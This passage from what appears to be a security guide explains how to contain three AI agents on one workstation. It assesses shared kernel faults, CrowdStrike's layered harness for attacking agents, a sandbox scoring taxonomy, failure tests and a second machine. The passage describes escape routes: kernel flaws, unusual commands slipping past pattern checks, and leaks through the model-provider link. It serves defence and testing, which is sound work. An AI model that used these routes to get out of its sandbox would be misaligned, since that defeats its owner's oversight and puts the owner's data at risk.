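The second control reduces the risk tenfold, the third by only 9%, and the fourth by almost nothing. Halving the probability of the shared fault would halve the total risk. These percentages are illustrative, and real flaws don't occur at random on each attempt, since an attack that works once usually works every time. But the calculation shows why the owner should look for shared faults before adding layers.

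The workstation has several:

- The host's kernel runs the sandboxes, the proxy, the broker and the control groups, so an attacker who takes it over controls all of them.
- One script may generate the settings for all three agents and repeat the same wrong mount in each.
- The broker's processes may use the same library to parse requests, with the same flaw.
- An update or restart can reset several controls at once.
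- The owner writes the rules, reviews the exceptions and reads the alerts, so one misunderstanding can affect every layer.

An additional control reduces this risk if it doesn't depend on the workstation's kernel. For example, the office router could block the workstation from reaching the file server, and that rule would still work after an attacker had taken over the kernel.

### CrowdStrike's seven layers

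The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that look for software flaws and practise attacks, so it has to assume that they will try to get out. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers, most of which have a counterpart on the workstation:

| CrowdStrike's layer | Closest part of the workstation |
|---|---|
| Separate network with a default-deny firewall | No network interface, and an egress proxy |
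| A dedicated virtual machine, never on a staff member's workstation | gVisor or a microVM, on the owner's workstation |
| Containers with filters on system calls | The restrictions on each agent's container |
| "ward", which limits each process's files and connections, adds credentials and keeps the log | Private folders, the broker, the proxy and the log process |
| Checks on every tool call | The broker's fixed list of actions |
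| Checks on every shell command, with human approval for some | Approval for a few transfers, no checks on commands |
| Limits on calls, time and spending | Control groups and hourly limits on mail |

CrowdStrike says none of its attacking agents has escaped, but doesn't say how many it has run or for how long. It also says some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. The company sells products for monitoring agents, so its article is partly an advertisement.

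The layers are only partly independent, though CrowdStrike calls them independent. The container restrictions and ward's file rules depend on the same kernel inside the virtual machine, so one flaw in that kernel could defeat both. CrowdStrike acknowledges that ward can't withstand such an attack and relies on the containers and the virtual machine instead. But the containers can only make the flaw harder to reach. If an attacker exploits it, the virtual machine and the network are the only remaining layers.

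In ward, a single supervisor process also runs the proxy, adds the credentials and writes the log. A flaw in it could affect all three jobs, so the workstation runs them in separate processes.

The company also claims that its network layer makes it impossible for data to leave. But the agents must be able to contact the model's provider, and Podala Narasimha lists that connection as a remaining route for sensitive data to leave. The workstation avoids this risk by running its own models.

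The command checks are of limited use because they look for known patterns, such as uploading code with Git, and CrowdStrike admits that an unfamiliar form of a command could get past them. The workstation can do without the checks because its agents can't directly reach the sites that such commands would contact.

Two of CrowdStrike's practices are worth adopting. It treats an unanswered approval request as refused, so an action that needs approval can't go ahead while the owner is asleep. It also gives each agent a time limit, which the agent needs approval to exceed. If the coding agent normally finishes in 40 minutes, a two-hour limit would rarely interrupt legitimate work and would stop a compromised agent from running all night.

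### A scale from 0 to 4

Counting layers doesn't show how strong each one is. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that appeared in March 2026, scores seven areas separately, from isolation of the computer to logging. The project's full text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines five levels of strength:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open internet access |
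| 1 | The program can ignore or avoid the rule | A proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the rule, and the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock |
| 4 | The thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates it | No network device, or a microVM |

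A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precise the control is. Switching off the network gets 4 for strength but only 1 for precision, because it blocks either all traffic or none.

Inner controls can't score higher than the boundary they depend on. Having no network device normally scores 4, and the coding agent gets that score in a microVM. Under gVisor it gets only 3, because gVisor itself scores 3 and an agent that escaped from it could use the host's network. The broker can score 4 in both cases because the credentials are outside the sandbox.

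Under these definitions, the gVisor demonstration scores roughly 3 for isolation from the host and 0 for network access and credentials. The taxonomy's developer says the most common set-up is a strong sandbox with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

The scale has some weaknesses. Control groups get a 3, although the owner can raise their limits at any time. Its definition of a 4 covers both a large QEMU virtual machine and a small Firecracker one, although Trail of Bits found Firecracker much harder to attack. The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score in each area, which ignores faults the products share.

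It counts data theft as addressed when file access, network access and credentials each score at least 2. The workstation would pass, but if the owner let the mail agent reply without approval, the agent could still send one supplier's price to another.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the scale but points out that it has no score for what happens after a sandbox fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The article also notes that most of the product scores come from documentation, not tests.

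### Tests that should fail

The owner can check the configuration by trying harmless requests that the workstation should refuse. Each test also needs a similar request that is allowed and succeeds. If the coding agent can't reach example.com, its download program may just be broken, so the owner should then check that the same program can fetch a package from the registry.

| Run from | Test | Expected result |
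|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Open an empty marker file in the mail agent's folder by its host path | No such file |
| Research agent | Connect to a test server in the coding agent's sandbox | No connection |
| Every agent | Connect to a public site without using the proxy, over IPv4 and IPv6 | No route |
| Every agent | Look up a public name directly | No answer |
| Coding agent | Ask the proxy for example.com | Refused, with a log entry |
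| Every agent | Ask the proxy for localhost, the office router and 169.254.169.254 | Refused, with log entries |
| Coding agent | Send the repository process a request that claims to come from the mail agent | Rejected, with the coding agent's name in the log |
| Mail agent | Send a message to one of the owner's own addresses that isn't approved | Refused |
| Every agent | Ask the model gateway for the server's version | Refused |
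| Coding agent | Use 2 GB while the owner has temporarily set the memory limit to 1 GB | Only a process in that sandbox ends |
| Every agent | Open its standing instructions for writing, then close them without writing | Refused |
| Another office computer | Scan the workstation for open ports | None |
| Spare disk | Read a copy of the system image after changing one block | The read fails |

The owner should also rehearse the stop script and time how long an alert takes to arrive. They should rerun the whole list, like the network tests, after every restart and update.

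The taxonomy comes with ast-probe, a program that runs similar checks from inside a sandbox. It opens protected files but writes nothing to them, and records the names and lengths of secrets but not their values. It has no access to logs or monitoring on the host, and may report no sandbox when it is running in a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel. It also doesn't have this owner's rules, so it can't check whether the broker refuses the wrong recipient.

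Passing every test shows that the known paths are closed on that day. It doesn't show that gVisor or the kernel has no flaws.

### When a second computer is simpler

CrowdStrike never runs its agents on staff workstations or shared hosts. This rule is stricter than most owners need, because CrowdStrike's agents are trained to carry out attacks. But the reasoning also applies to the coding agent, which runs packages written by strangers on the same machine as a mailbox.

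Moving the coding agent to a second computer removes many of the shared faults, because the two machines have separate kernels, memory, processor caches and disks. A package that took over the coding computer completely would still have to exploit another flaw to reach the mail. The agent needs 24 GB of memory and 8 cores, so a small desktop with 32 GB and no large GPU would be enough. The agent could use the model on the workstation through a single port.

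That port then becomes the most exposed path, and the gateway behind it must authenticate the second computer. The other precautions are still necessary. If the second computer is plugged into the office network without restrictions, it could reach the file server that the workstation's proxy blocks, so it needs its own firewalled connection. Injected text can still arrive in the research notes, and the owner now has two systems to update.

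A second computer is the better choice if the coding agent has to run its own programs on a GPU, because the driver and the Rowhammer attacks then threaten everything else on the card. It is also better if the owner can't install kernel patches within a few days, or if one agent handles data whose loss would cost far more than the hardware, such as client files at a law firm.

Giving each agent its own machine is less suitable when the agents exchange files all day, or when there are 30 of them. In that case, the owner can group the agents by what they are allowed to see and give each group a computer. For the three agents here, one machine is reasonable as long as the owner patches it promptly and the coding agent doesn't use the GPU.
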